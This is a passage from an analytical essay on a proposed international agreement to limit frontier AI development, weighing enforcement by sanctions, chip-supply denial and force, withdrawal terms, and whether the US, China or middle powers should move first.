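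The Security Council could provide the missing authority, since its decisions bind every UN member and it can approve sanctions or force. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to control exports that could help others build weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France, as well as American and Chinese support. Members can refuse to sell chips without the council's approval, although trade agreements might limit this.

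Military force has had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, which damaged Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors knew less about what was left. No country bombed North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Several countries that might refuse an AI agreement, including India, France and Russia, already have nuclear weapons, so a threat of force would be most believable against countries without them, such as the United Arab Emirates.

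### Giving up the chips on leaving

A member of the draft agreement could withdraw on 12 months' notice, on much the same grounds as in the test bans. During that year it would have to remove or disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and all its equipment for making advanced chips. Members could still take action against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They want to prevent a state from building up capacity as a member and then leaving with it.

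India's planned cluster in Gujarat would have more than a million H100-equivalents, worth over $31 billion at 2025 prices. If India joined and later withdrew, it would lose all of them. The United States would likewise have to give up about 14.4 million, worth some $450 billion, but only China would have much chance of forcing it to. The rule would therefore bind small members more tightly than the United States and China, which wrote it.

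Such terms could easily keep states from joining. The founders of the 1963 test ban accepted China's absence partly because they could leave on three months' notice. In 1996 India objected even to a conference on speeding up ratification because it feared hidden sanctions, and it would presumably object at least as strongly to a clause that mentions military action. States that joined would still risk attack, since Article XII applies to members too.

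MIRI replies that staying outside would be worse for governments than joining. A country that joined could use AI chips for permitted work, while one that refused would have trouble getting chips and might have its projects sabotaged. In a separate essay, MIRI compares the agreement to Churchill's alliance with the Soviet Union, whose government he detested, against Nazi Germany. If leaders saw superintelligence as a comparable threat, they would accept sacrifices and partners that they now reject. Scher and colleagues also argue that stating the rules on force openly makes them a better deterrent and lets the agreement limit their misuse.

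This is a reasonable account of how frightened governments would behave, and MIRI admits that the threat may not yet be clear enough. But the holdouts would probably be governments that were not frightened, and to them Article XII might look like permission for the United States and China to bomb competitors. The promise not to retaliate would still be useful to those two countries, because neither would have to fear that the other would defend a target. They could make it privately and leave it out of the treaty they asked India or Brazil to sign.

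### Who moves first

Scher and colleagues outline a path that begins with the United States and China. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two countries would first declare that they would not start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries could volunteer similar information on standard forms. Binding limits would come after the two countries had tested ways to check how chips were being used.

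Others would have the middle powers go first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses this term for advanced economies other than the two countries that develop the leading models. It includes France and Canada because the models of their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below California's legal threshold for frontier AI.

The most detailed plan comes from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would narrowly meet both thresholds, with roughly 21 percent of output and 23 percent of population, so neither the United States nor China could block the agreement. Members would ban exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of their AI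 services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, all members would increase penalties together, up to a full economic embargo, and in extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The plan's backers hope that one superpower would eventually join to escape the penalties and that the other would then have to follow.

The leading AI states would be the holdouts under this plan, which changes what members could do.

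| Measure | United States and China as members | Middle powers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Chips, monitored computing and existing leading models | Money, shared clusters and access to members' markets |
| Limits on trade | Most countries would find them costly | Members would lose the best AI services themselves |
| Denial of supply | Strong if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cooperate | Strong against new chips if the same suppliers and Japan cooperate; weak against chips already in use |
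| Force | Possible against states without nuclear weapons | Unrealistic against either superpower |

The middle powers' best tool would be to deny supplies to states that stay outside. Besides ASML's machines and Korean memory, chipmakers depend on the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO for silicon wafers and on several Japanese firms for light-sensitive chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The European Union would bring in ASML, but the plan's entry rule would let the agreement start without Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

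Forethought would use the same leverage for a smaller goal. It suggests that middle powers supply the United States with chips in return for access to its best AI, and threaten to sell to China if Washington refuses. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would now consider. The deal would not by itself limit training, and carrying out the threat would help China build more.

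Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for its honesty about how much pressure its goal would take, but calls the plan "an outright impossible sell" because it gives governments no way to back down and any member could gain a great deal by deserting the others. For example, Washington could offer the Netherlands or Japan a private deal, leaving the remaining members to bear more of the retaliation. Leicht also thinks using the chip supply as a weapon would be "economically suicidal" for the suppliers. Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks both superpowers may try to thwart middle powers that act independently.

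The middle powers also could not easily replace what they gave up. Brookings doubts that any coalition of them could come close to what the largest American companies spend. They are therefore better placed to influence an agreement between the United States and China than to force one on them. Suppliers whose cooperation such an agreement would need could ask for a seat on its council or milder withdrawal terms in return.

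### Entry terms that could work together

Drafters could let the agreement start with a small core by requiring only the United States and China to ratify it before it takes effect. Naming the two countries would be simpler than setting a threshold by share of computing capacity. The ozone treaty's two-thirds threshold would work badly for AI because the United States, with about 72 percent of capacity, would meet it alone, and no group could meet it without the United States. China's ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90 percent, and then countries with about half of the remaining capacity would also have to join.

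Any other state should be able to join under the same cap without the founders' approval. Otherwise the trade restrictions would punish countries that wanted to join but could not. An exemption for non-members that comply, like the one in the ozone treaty, would suit Taiwan, which could accept inspections and keep trading without signing as a state.

The core might also want South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to ratify before it stopped making or selling chips. If the agreement required all three, each could demand concessions, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. A waiver would let the United States and China go ahead after six months without any supplier that had not ratified. Both of them would still have to ratify, since a cap on only one would defeat the purpose.

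A deadline would give other countries a reason to decide. Those that joined within a year, for example, could receive help with monitoring costs and a vote on the next change to the thresholds. After that, members would stop selling chips to countries still outside. Scher and colleagues think the next developer would need two years to catch up, and a deadline much longer than a year would use up most of that time.

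Members would also need a right to respond if an outsider's AI programme grew. The 1930 naval treaty let members match ships built by outsiders, but matching an outsider's training run that the agreement forbids its members would add to the danger. The agreement could instead let members cut off more supplies first, then add chips at monitored sites, and resume training only if those steps failed.

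The notice period for withdrawal would limit this protection. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up when a pause begins, but only 8.6 months once the pause has lasted a year. A member that had to give 12 months' notice, as in the draft, could be overtaken before it was free to resume training. Three months' notice, as in the 1963 treaty, would prevent that but would also let a member that wanted to race leave nine months sooner.
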